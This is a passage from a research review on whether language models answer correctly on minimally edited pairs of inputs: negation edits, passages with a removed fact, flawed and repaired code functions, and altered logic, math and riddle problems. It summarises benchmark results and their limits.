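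A model may also give the answer stated in a text without understanding the text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured the probability that 26 open models assigned to a sentence with and without that sentence in the prompt. Including the sentence made the models more likely to repeat it, even when it was false or answered a different question. The effect was weaker in larger models, but copying could still explain some of the cases where a model agrees with a single false sentence. A longer passage that mentions several directors would be a harder test, because the model would have to pick the right name.

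*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), a study of questions about Mexican regulations, provides better evidence that recent models use the text they are given. Ten models answered the same questions with and without the relevant text. They got 16% to 36% right without it and 97% to 100% right with it, so memory can't explain their high scores. However, this comparison removes all the evidence at once, so it doesn't show whether the models would detect one missing fact in a passage that otherwise looks complete. PFaithBench tests this but includes no commercial models.

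### Changing a negation

The CondaQA benchmark (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tests whether models understand what a negation implies. Crowd workers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation and edited each in three ways. A paraphrase edit rewords the negated statement but keeps its meaning, an affirmative edit reverses the negation, and a scope edit changes what the negation covers.

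In one passage, it is illegal during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak to sell alcohol or even transport it outside the home. In the version with the scope edit, sales are illegal but transport remains legal. The workers wrote questions about what the original statement implied, then answered them for all four versions of the passage.

The best model in 2022 was UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, which Ravichander and colleagues trained on CondaQA's own examples.

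| Result (%) | UnifiedQA-v2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single questions | 73.3 | 91.9 |
| Original and paraphrase both right | 72.8 | 93.7 |
| Original and scope edit both right | 55.7 | 86.5 |
| Original and affirmative edit both right | 57.2 | 88.2 |
| All four versions right | 42.2 | 81.6 |

A smaller version of the model, trained and tested without the passages, still had 52.3% accuracy, but it got all four versions right for only 11.8% of questions. Requiring all four answers to be correct therefore gives much less credit for guessing from the question alone.

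About 30% of the scope edits left the correct answer unchanged, so the score for scope edits combines the ability to keep a correct answer with the ability to change it when needed. Ravichander and colleagues separated the two by looking at questions the model had answered correctly for the original passage. The model was right again 91.0% of the time when the scope edit preserved the answer but only 63.2% of the time when the edit changed it, so its main weakness was failing to change its answer when it should have.

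These 2022 scores come from models that predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how today's strongest systems would perform. Researchers still use CondaQA to test ways of training small models, as in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) and Tan and Blanco's *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026).

Newer models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly, for example changing "What is the capital of Spain?" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would then be correct, yet GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The open models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it.

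This tests how well a model reads the question, since the edit leaves any accompanying passage or picture unchanged. The questions are also strange enough that a model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant. Stacked negations were the hardest category for GPT-5.4 in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), and it was consistent on only half of them. Neither result shows how well a current model would detect a change in the scope of a negation in a passage.

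### Is answering from memory a fault?

In PFaithBench, a model fails if it answers "1852" when the passage no longer contains the date, even though 1852 is the correct year, because it was told to use only the passage. Following that instruction matters a great deal in some settings. For example, someone checking a contract for a deadline needs to know if there isn't one, and a plausible date from the model's memory would hide the omission. The remembered fact may also be out of date.

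Without that instruction, the same answer can be helpful. A person who wants to know when Massachusetts made schooling compulsory is not helped by "I don't know" if the model could have given the correct year. DeclineCraft therefore accepts correct answers from either documents or memory, and treats declining as correct only when both are insufficient. Thakur and colleagues also found that when the prompt allowed answers only from the supplied text, models declined many questions they could have answered.

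A model could serve both needs by replying that the passage doesn't give the year, but that it remembers 1852. PFaithBench would still count this as over-answering, because its grader is told to treat a concrete answer after a disclaimer as an answer. This is consistent with the rules the models received, but it means the over-answering rate doesn't distinguish a model that says it is relying on memory from one that presents a guess as if it came from the passage.

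Tests that replace facts in a text differ in which response they count as correct. ConFiQA rewards a model for following the altered text. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) makes a very similar edit, swapping the correct answer in a passage for a plausible wrong one, but there the correct response is to notice the problem and decline to answer. A model that always follows the text would do well on the first test and fail the second, so their scores can't be compared without knowing which response each one rewards.

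Jeripity Venkata tested how well models adapt to such instructions by using the same false sentences with two prompts. When told to answer only from the document, the five models followed the false sentence nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

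## Can models tell a flawed function from its repaired version?

When programmers fix a security flaw, they create a pair of contexts that researchers can use to test a model. Most software projects keep every past version of their code, so researchers can retrieve a function (a named block of code that does one job) from just before and just after the fix. The two versions are often almost identical, but a model should report a flaw only in the first.

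A small example appears in the work of Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*. One function deletes the spaces at the end of a text. It starts at the last character and moves backwards for as long as it finds spaces:

```
while (isspace(message[len]))
```

If the text contains nothing but spaces, the loop continues past the beginning and can overwrite other data. The repaired version adds a condition that stops it in time:

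```
while (len >= 0 && isspace(message[len]))
```

The line that deletes the spaces is the same in both versions. Many real fixes also leave the dangerous code in place. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 real fixes and found that 113 left every exploitable statement unchanged. Fifty-eight only added code, typically a check before the dangerous step. A model that only looks for dangerous steps would therefore give the same answer to both versions. To tell them apart, a model has to work out whether a check makes the step safe.

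### Early results on PrimeVul

Many studies take their pairs from PrimeVul, which Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. It contains 5,480 pairs of functions written in C or C++, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. Older collections often labelled functions as flawed just because a security fix had changed them, although programmers may change other code in the same fix. PrimeVul labels a function as flawed only if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the flaw's entry in a public database points to it.

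PrimeVul also has a much larger test set of unpaired functions, fewer than 3% of which are flawed. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul, was 97.0% accurate on this set. A program that never reported a flaw would have been 97.3% accurate. On the paired functions, StarCoder2 labeled both versions correctly in only 2.3% of pairs and labeled both as not flawed in 88.3%.

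GPT-4 tended to make the opposite error. When Ding and colleagues showed it two examples and asked for a verdict, it labeled both versions correctly in 5.1% of the pairs and flagged both as flawed in 71.6%. When asked to reason step by step, it labeled 12.9% of the pairs correctly and swapped the two labels in 8.3%, for a slightly positive net score of about 0.05. They concluded that this was no better than guessing because random answers got 22.7% of the pairs right, but random answers also swapped the labels in 24.7%.

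### Results for 68 models in 2026

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published a much larger test. They ran seven models through online services on pairs from five published collections and a sixth that they had assembled themselves. They also ran 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs from their own collection. Each model received one function at a time and had to begin its answer with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". It classified every function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

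The table shows the results on the 1,000 pairs for the seven models and for Qwen3.6-27B, one of the best open models. It gives the four outcomes as percentages of pairs.

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7 | 51.8 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
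| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the flawed functions, but also 84% of the repaired ones. A test without repaired versions would have shown only the first, impressive figure. Its F1 of 0.67 is the same as Grok 4.3's, yet Grok passed more than twice as many pairs. Differences like this explain why F1 hardly correlated with the pair score in the earlier comparison.

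The reversed pairs change the ranking again. Qwen3-8B, a small model, passed more pairs than Opus 4.8 because it changed its verdict more often, in 32% of pairs compared with about 20% for Opus. When Opus did change its verdict, it got the direction right 90% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B.

Pair scores were low on all six collections, ranging from 6% to 25% for the seven models. On PrimeVul they ranged from 7% to 18%, close to GPT-4's 12.9% from 2024. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different prompts and samples. The seven models are also older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

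#### Do the models respond to the fix at all?

Only three of the 68 models passed more than 25% of the pairs, the score expected from a coin flip. A fairer baseline is the null model described earlier, which ignores the fix and has an expected net score of zero. The 95% confidence interval of the net score included zero for 37 models, was entirely above zero for 30, and was entirely below zero for one.

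They then checked whether a model's two verdicts were independent of each other. Opus 4.8 flagged 63% of all functions, so it would have flagged both versions in about 40% of pairs if its verdicts were independent, but it flagged both in 53%. For 64 of the 68 models, a statistical test showed that the two verdicts agreed more often than independent verdicts would. Three of the other four flagged practically every function, which left almost no dependence for the test to detect.

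Gemma 3 12B, an especially clear case, gave the same verdict on both versions in 93% of the 1,000 pairs. It judged both versions correctly in 35 pairs and got both wrong in another 35. A model that judged the shared code and overlooked the fix would produce results like these.

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text shared by both versions determines the verdicts. This describes models like Gemma 3 12B well but is too strong for Grok 4.3 or Opus 4.8. Those two models' verdicts also depend mostly on the shared text, but the fix moves them in the right direction much more often than in the wrong one.

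#### Could the procedure explain the low scores?

A program might misread a model's answer, for instance if the verdict line doesn't match the analysis below it. To check this, Cichoń and Dmitruk used three other language models to classify the conclusion of each full analysis. For the median model, using these classifications changed the pair score by only 0.1 percentage points.

One large exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b modified not to refuse requests. In 99% of pairs, it wrote "vulnerable" on the verdict line for both the flawed function and the repaired one. Its analyses often reached a different conclusion from its verdict line, so its pair score rose from 0.6% to 16–18% when other models judged the analyses.

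A low limit on answer length can also stop a model before it reaches a verdict. PrimeVul's original settings allowed 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of its answers under that limit. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens increased its pair score on 90 pairs from 6.7% to 8.9%, with a confidence interval of −2.2 to +6.7 points for the change. The limit therefore can't explain most of GPT-5.2's failures, but results from one model on 90 pairs are weak evidence of how the limit affects other models.

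### Is there a trace of the fix inside the model?

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, might distinguish the two versions even if its verdicts do not. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this by training a probe, a simple classifier, on activations averaged over each function. They trained it on labelled functions from some software projects and tested it on functions from others.

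The probe had an easier task than the model. It scored each version and was right about a pair if the flawed version scored higher, so guessing would be right half the time. For six open models, the probes were right on 81% to 82% of pairs. When Cichoń and Dmitruk rescored the models' own verdicts as rankings, counting ties as coin flips, the models were right on only 50% to 57%.

Much of the probes' success could come from length. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always labeling the shorter version as flawed beats every probe. To control for this, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe was still right on 78% of these pairs. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and symbols in the code was right on 64%, so the probes were detecting more than length and vocabulary.

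But on 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, the median probe was right only 55% of the time. This suggests that the probes mainly detect the kinds of code that fixes tend to add. In the example with the spaces, a probe might have learned that conditions such as `len >= 0` are common in repaired functions. It could then often choose the right version without detecting that the original loop could run too far.

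The study also did not show that the models use this information. Cichoń and Dmitruk could have tested this by altering the activations that the probe relies on and checking whether the verdict changed, but they did not. They also didn't train a probe on a network with random weights, which would have shown how much of the result depends on what the model had learned. The probe results make it unlikely that the model represents the two versions in the same way, but they don't show that it has identified which one is flawed.

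Other probe studies found weaker signals when the probe could not compare two versions of the same function. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026), probes had at best a 0.648 chance of scoring a flawed function above a randomly chosen secure one, where 0.5 is guessing. The study's probes were much better at distinguishing one type of flaw from another, with a median of 0.877. The activations therefore seem to contain more information about what kind of weakness the code involves than about whether the code is actually flawed.

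*Reva* (2026) describes a detector built from a probe. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it correctly judged about 66% of single functions in PrimeVul data that the probe had not trained on. On balanced pairs, this corresponds to a net score of about 0.32, higher than any of the 68 models achieved with their own verdicts. However, the two results come from different samples, and the probe had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled pairs.

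### Showing both versions at once

The studies described so far present each function separately. A model given both versions in one prompt can compare them. It may also answer as if exactly one version is flawed, in which case guessing would get about half the pairs right.

In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) showed one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, safe and unsafe versions of the same function, either separately or together. They took the code from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of artificial programs, and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. The reported score was 60.7% when the model saw the versions separately and 86.2% when it saw them together.

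The 60.7% is an item accuracy, although Li and colleagues describe it as the share of pairs with every answer correct. It is the average of Llama's accuracy on the unsafe functions (55.2%) and the safe ones (66.3%). A pair score can't exceed the lower of these two accuracies, so Llama's was at most 55.2%. If the 86.2% is a pair score, showing both versions together raised the pair score by at least 31 points. If it is also an item accuracy, accuracy rose by about 25 points.

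They also tested altered programs in which extra conditions determine whether the unsafe code ever runs. The score fell from 36.9% with separate questions to 12.3% with joint ones. Li and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen the original Juliet programs in training, where safe and unsafe code often appear side by side, but not the altered ones. Stricter scoring could be a simpler explanation, because the 36.9% is again an item accuracy, and two independent answers that are each right 36.9% of the time would both be right only about 14% of the time.

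The experiment therefore gives some evidence that presenting both versions together helps on familiar artificial code, but it can't show how a stronger model would do on real fixes. Comparing two versions is also more like reviewing a proposed fix than searching for an unknown flaw.

### What a single function leaves out

A reader may be unable to judge some of these pairs correctly from the function alone. For example, the loop that deletes spaces is harmless without the extra condition if the rest of the program guarantees that the text contains at least one letter. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend giving models more of the surrounding code. Pinzger and colleagues had to replace four of the pairs they first drew because the effect of the flaw was visible only in other functions.

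Cichoń and Dmitruk did not test people, so nobody knows how high a pair score an expert could reach under the same conditions. Wrong labels also lower the highest possible score. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier research that found between 20% and 71% of the labels wrong in collections built from security fixes. The labels for half of their own 1,000 pairs are more reliable, because someone had reproduced the flaw by running the program. Even when the original flaw is labeled correctly, the repaired function may contain another, and a model that reported it would be marked wrong.

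Access to more code has helped only modestly in some tests. Yildiz and colleagues let GPT-4o look up the functions that call the function being tested and the functions that it calls. The table shows GPT-4o's results on JitVul, their collection of pairs.

| GPT-4o on JitVul | Pair score (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Function only, told to reason step by step | 15.0 | 0.62 |
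| Can look up related functions | 17.6 | 0.58 |
| Can look up related functions, told to reason step by step | 19.1 | 0.58 |

Each change alone greatly raised the pair score, but combining them added little. F1 fell in every case, so anyone choosing a method by F1 would have picked the one that passed almost no pairs. The lookup method also requires the model to reason between searches, so its advantage over the first row may not come from the extra code alone.

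Yildiz and colleagues found that models often missed the cause of the flaw in the original function, then speculated about problems with the new check in the repaired one. This fits a finding in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) that the models it studied almost never misread a program's local structure. They mostly identified what the code contained but misjudged whether it was safe.

Giving models information about known flaws doesn't solve the problem either. Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, compared systems that search a database for similar flaws before giving a verdict. With 22 open models, the best combination passed 22% of PrimeVul pairs. In a separate experiment, they supplied the relevant knowledge directly to rule out search failures, and the pair score reached only 51%.

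In November 2026, Pinzger and colleagues gave models access to the whole project and obtained a better result. One AI agent searches the code for suspicious statements, and a second tries to confirm each one. The system calls the function flawed if the second agent confirms any of them. With Claude Opus 5.5, it passed 42.0% of 200 PrimeVul pairs. Opus 4.8 passed only 9% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's PrimeVul sample, but the model, the procedure and the available code all differ, so it isn't clear which of them explains the improvement.

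The system still raised many false alarms, confirming a supposed flaw in 23% to 61% of the repaired functions, depending on the model. Under a more lenient rule that also takes the explanations into account, Opus 5.5 passed 75.5% of the pairs. Many warnings about repaired functions probably don't count as errors under this rule, since requiring a good explanation of the original flaw could not raise the score by itself. The model's score therefore depends heavily on which warnings count as errors.

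A system called Phoenix has a higher published score on PrimeVul, 64.4%. Pinzger and colleagues point out that Phoenix first writes a specification of how the code should behave, using both versions of the function and the official description of the flaw. The models that decide whether the function is flawed therefore receive information about the correct answer.

In all these tests, the model judges one chosen function. In 2026, AI-assisted audits of whole software projects found serious flaws in real programs, so low pair scores do not show that models can't find flaws. An auditor can decide where to look and can run the program to check a suspicion before reporting it. One confirmed flaw may make an audit worthwhile even if many other suspicions are wrong, whereas in a pair test, a false alarm about the repaired version cancels the credit for finding the flaw. Someone still has to investigate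 the false alarms in an audit, and a model that flags 84% of repaired functions would leave that person almost the entire program to check.

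## Do models solve both a reasoning problem and its altered version?

An edit to a reasoning problem can make the original solution steps invalid. A model that saw many similar problems in training might follow those steps anyway.

### Logic

In a simple logic problem, a rule states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and a second sentence adds that it is raining. The answer to "Is the ground wet?" is yes, and the answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is no. This pair comes from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 study with 350 families of questions, 50 for each of seven types of reasoning. A family consists of an original question and four reworded versions. For the rain problem, they are:

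| Version | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | yes |
| Contrapositive | The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | yes |
| Double negation | The question gains two negatives that cancel out: is it not true that the ground isn't wet? | yes |
| Negation flip | The question gains a single "not" | no |
| Passive voice | The question becomes "Is the ground made wet?" | yes |

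Some families replace one of these with another rewording, such as turning "not both" into "at least one is not" (one of De Morgan's laws) or rephrasing a statement about "all" or "some". Only the negation flip should change the answer.

Sometimes even the negation flip leaves the answer unchanged. In one family, the rule is that every dog is a mammal, and the question is whether a certain mammal must be a dog. The negation flip changes the question to "Can we rule out that this animal is a dog?" The answer to both is no. A model that always answers "no" gets all five versions right, so this family can't reveal a same-answer failure.

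The table shows results from April 2026, in per cent. The two GPT-5.4 models had their optional reasoning setting turned off. The middle columns show how often a model's answer to a reworded question fits its own answer to the original.

| Model | Original right | Contrapositive fits | Double negation fits | Negation flip fits | Passive fits | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 |
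| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 96.9 |

(The study describes the middle columns as the share of families with both answers right. That can't be correct, because Claude Sonnet 4 scores 96.9% for negation flips but got only 95.1% of the originals right.)

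A model is less likely to get all five questions in a family right than both questions in a pair, even if it has no particular weakness. If it has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, it would get every question right in about 94% of pairs but only 86% of families. GPT-5.4's 86.6% could therefore come from a small error rate spread over many questions.

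GPT-5.4-mini completes only 60.3% of the families, too few for that explanation. If it were 98.9% accurate on every version and its errors were independent, it would complete about 95%. Most of its failures come from the contrapositive and double negation, and almost none come from the passive voice. Multiplying its rates for the separate edits predicts about 59%, close to the actual figure. So the score is low because two of the edits are difficult for the model, and requiring every version to be correct lowers it further.

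OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model released in 2025, has nearly solved the test. All of the test's questions come from templates, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles a long argument in ordinary prose.

### Mathematics

Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem changes the answer but usually not the method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025) compares such edits with edits that make the original method fail. Its 279 original problems come from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each, changing as few words as possible. Both versions have a new answer, but the original method still works for only one of them.

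In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the three sit next to each other, so the answer is 1/12.

In the version that needs a new method, the three present in a specific order. The first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. In each of the 10 groups of three neighbours, the person in the middle has to present second, which leaves two possible orders. The answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

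Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered this version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about a third of its failures, it reduced the new condition to "all three are neighbours" and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models available by early 2025 and reported accuracy for each version separately. The last column of the table below uses the limits derived earlier to give the range of pair scores these accuracies allow for the original and the new-method version. All figures are percentages.

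| Model | Original | Same method | New method | Possible pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 73–78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 71–78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 55–67 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 6–39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 3–39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 0–10 |

The best models of early 2025 solved nearly all the altered problems that the original method could still solve. Every model scored lower when the change required a new method, but this doesn't show that the models were applying the old one. Huang and colleagues deliberately made these versions harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or choosing numbers too large for trying every case. People would probably do worse on them too, but the study includes no human scores for comparison.

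The errors themselves are better evidence of memorisation. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all to problems the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning the model had kept an old assumption or used a familiar technique without checking whether it still applied. With only 20 solutions per model, these shares are rough, and the difference between the models could easily be chance.

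Models rarely gave the original problem's answer to the altered version. For 15 of the 18 models, such answers made up less than 10% of the errors on the new-method problems. When many answers are possible, a model can follow the old method and still give a new wrong answer, so counting only the errors that repeat the original answer would miss most of these cases.

Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem with its solution before asking about the altered one. This helped nearly all models when both problems could be solved by the same method. When the altered one needed a different method, the example helped with some problems and misled the models on others, and most models gained less than five points overall.

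#### Edits that make a problem easier

If the altered version is easier than the original, extra difficulty can't explain a lower score on it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, wrote 80 questions of this kind, based on ten well-known puzzles. One of the ten is the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits produces another pair every month. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. Qwen3-32B rejected the literal reading as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual sequence.

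They also added unusual conditions to 84 competition problems. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only 29.6% of the altered ones. Its pair score on these problems was therefore at most 29.6%.

Some of these failures may be reasonable, since someone who sends a famous puzzle with one odd word may have made a mistake, and the models often answered as if that were the case. When Jang and colleagues added a statement to the prompt that the problem contained no errors, along with an instruction to follow it as written, Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems rose to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording, but it still failed most of them.

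The answer key may also contain errors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new conditions, o4-mini filtered out invalid problems, and a person with mathematical training reviewed the rest. Yet o4-mini solved only 19.1% of the altered AIME problems it had helped select. That low score could reflect a real failure by the model or errors in the reference answers.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar pattern with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions written by hand. They tested eleven models, the newest from May 2025. The strongest solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often repeating the original solution. The best of five small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave 74 correct answers, so it solved at most half of the altered puzzles.

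### Everyday physical and social knowledge

Questions about everyday life often have several acceptable answers, which makes pairs harder to score. One solution is to write two contexts and two outcomes, so that each outcome fits one context better. For example, the contexts could be "Ali held the door open for Ben" and "Ali shut the door on Ben", and the outcomes "Ben thanked him" and "Ben was annoyed".

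Let $p(t \mid c)$ be the probability a model gives to outcome $t$ after context $c$. The model gets the item right if each outcome is more probable after its own context than after the other:

$$p(t_1 \mid c_1) > p(t_1 \mid c_2) \quad \text{and} \quad p(t_2 \mid c_2) > p(t_2 \mid c_1)$$

Each comparison uses the same outcome twice, so it doesn't matter if one outcome is a more common sentence than the other. A model that ranked at random would pass a quarter of the items.

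This rule is lenient, like the matching rule for pictures and captions. A model can pass even if it still rates thanks as more likely than annoyance after Ali shuts the door, because the rule doesn't compare the two outcomes with each other.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, asked for full answers instead. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, three girls share an umbrella on the way to school and none gets wet, because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas, so the umbrellas keep them dry.

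A June 2026 paper reported results for nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which answered every question ten times. On average, the models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People found the riddles harder than the altered versions. The models' averages imply a mean pair score between about 36% and 51%.

Every model did worse on the altered versions, and in 90.8% of their errors on those versions, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least. It averaged 91% over both versions, so its pair score (the share of problems it solved in both versions) must have been at least 82%. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest accuracy, at 58.5%.

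Fascendini and colleagues graded more generously than they had planned, accepting any answer that logically resolved the problem. Some riddles turned out to have sensible literal answers, and some altered versions could still have inventive ones. For instance, the girls might have had a very large umbrella. The change avoided penalising models for such replies. The models still did worse on the altered versions under the stricter original rule.

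### What a character believes

Stories about beliefs test whether a model can separate what a character knows from what is true. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back for her marble, she will look in the basket, because she falsely believes the marble is still there.

In a true-belief version, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so she will look in the box. The marble ends up in the same place in both stories, and the edit changes only what Sally saw.

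A model can solve either story alone with a fixed rule. Always naming the marble's first location works for the false-belief story, and always naming its current location works for the true-belief one. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a related principle from psychology, that a good test should involve a mental state different from the test-taker's own. The false-belief story does this, but a model could still answer it correctly by saying "basket" whenever it recognises the plot.

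*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) tests models that accept both images and text, and reports accuracy on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together. It also includes second-order questions, which are about one character's beliefs about another's. If Anne doesn't know that Sally watched her through the window, she will expect Sally to look in the basket, although Sally will look in the box. Changing whether Anne noticed Sally changes the answer but not Sally's own belief.

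A harder kind of edit gives the character new evidence that may be irrelevant. Suppose when Sally returns, she hears either a noise from the corridor or a marble rolling inside the box. Only the second sound gives her a good reason to change her mind. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests this distinction with cues from six senses, asking whether a character should revise a belief and what the new belief should be. A model that assumes every new cue changes the character's mind would fail when the cue is irrelevant, much like the imagined answerer that changes its answer after any edit.

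### Do larger models and explicit reasoning close the gap?

In the logic study, size made a large difference when the reasoning setting was off. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini got the same share of originals right, but the share of families completed was 26 percentage points higher for the larger model. Stronger models also lost less accuracy in the mathematics test when the method changed. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by almost three quarters, and o1-mini's by about a sixth. But o1-mini had explicit reasoning as well as greater general ability, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

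Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's family score from 60.3% to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, because large gains on some types of question offset a large drop on another. Its score rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on common fallacies with "if", but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some".

The collapse occurred because GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" too often when reasoning. On these 250 questions, it gave that answer 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it, and every one was wrong according to the answer key. Outside this category, reasoning raised the share of completed families from 85.7% to 97.7%.

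Some of these cautious answers might be defensible. In modern logic, "all dragons breathe fire" counts as true if there are no dragons, so it doesn't follow that some dragons breathe fire. If the test includes inferences from "all" to "some" without stating that such things exist, "Cannot be determined" is a reasonable answer. Part of the collapse could then come from a disagreement about logical conventions.

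Merely asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt had almost no effect. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 1.4 points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged.

#### When reasoning makes things worse

Reasoning lowered scores on Jang and colleagues' puzzles and problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on the altered versions for 2025 models that could run with thinking on or off.

| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | AIME, off | AIME, on |
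|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |

The AIME set has only 34 altered problems, so the smaller differences there mean little. The puzzle results for the first three models are much clearer. Size didn't help here either, since Qwen3-235B did no better than the 32-billion-parameter version.

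o4-mini was the best model in the logic study but the worst on these puzzles, where it scored 29.5%. Extra steps help on the logic test because a double negation has to be worked out. A puzzle about infertile rabbits needs almost no work, and extra steps give the model more chances to abandon the plain reading.

Limiting the amount of thinking didn't make Qwen3-32B reliable on both versions. When Jang and colleagues stopped its thinking after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. With or without the limit, its accuracy on one of the two versions was below 30%, so its pair score was too.

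The riddle results from 2026 are indirect evidence that reasoning may now help with such edits. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used a thinking mode. But *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a long hidden chain of reasoning even when the request had no reasoning setting. If Gemini did the same with the riddles, reasoning could explain part of its lead over the other eight models.

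#### An economics exam with irrelevant passages

Akimitsu's main experiment tested whether reasoning protects models from irrelevant text. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The typical passage added 37 words to a problem of about 226 words. Akimitsu also varied whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and ran each version five times, for about 45,000 graded answers.

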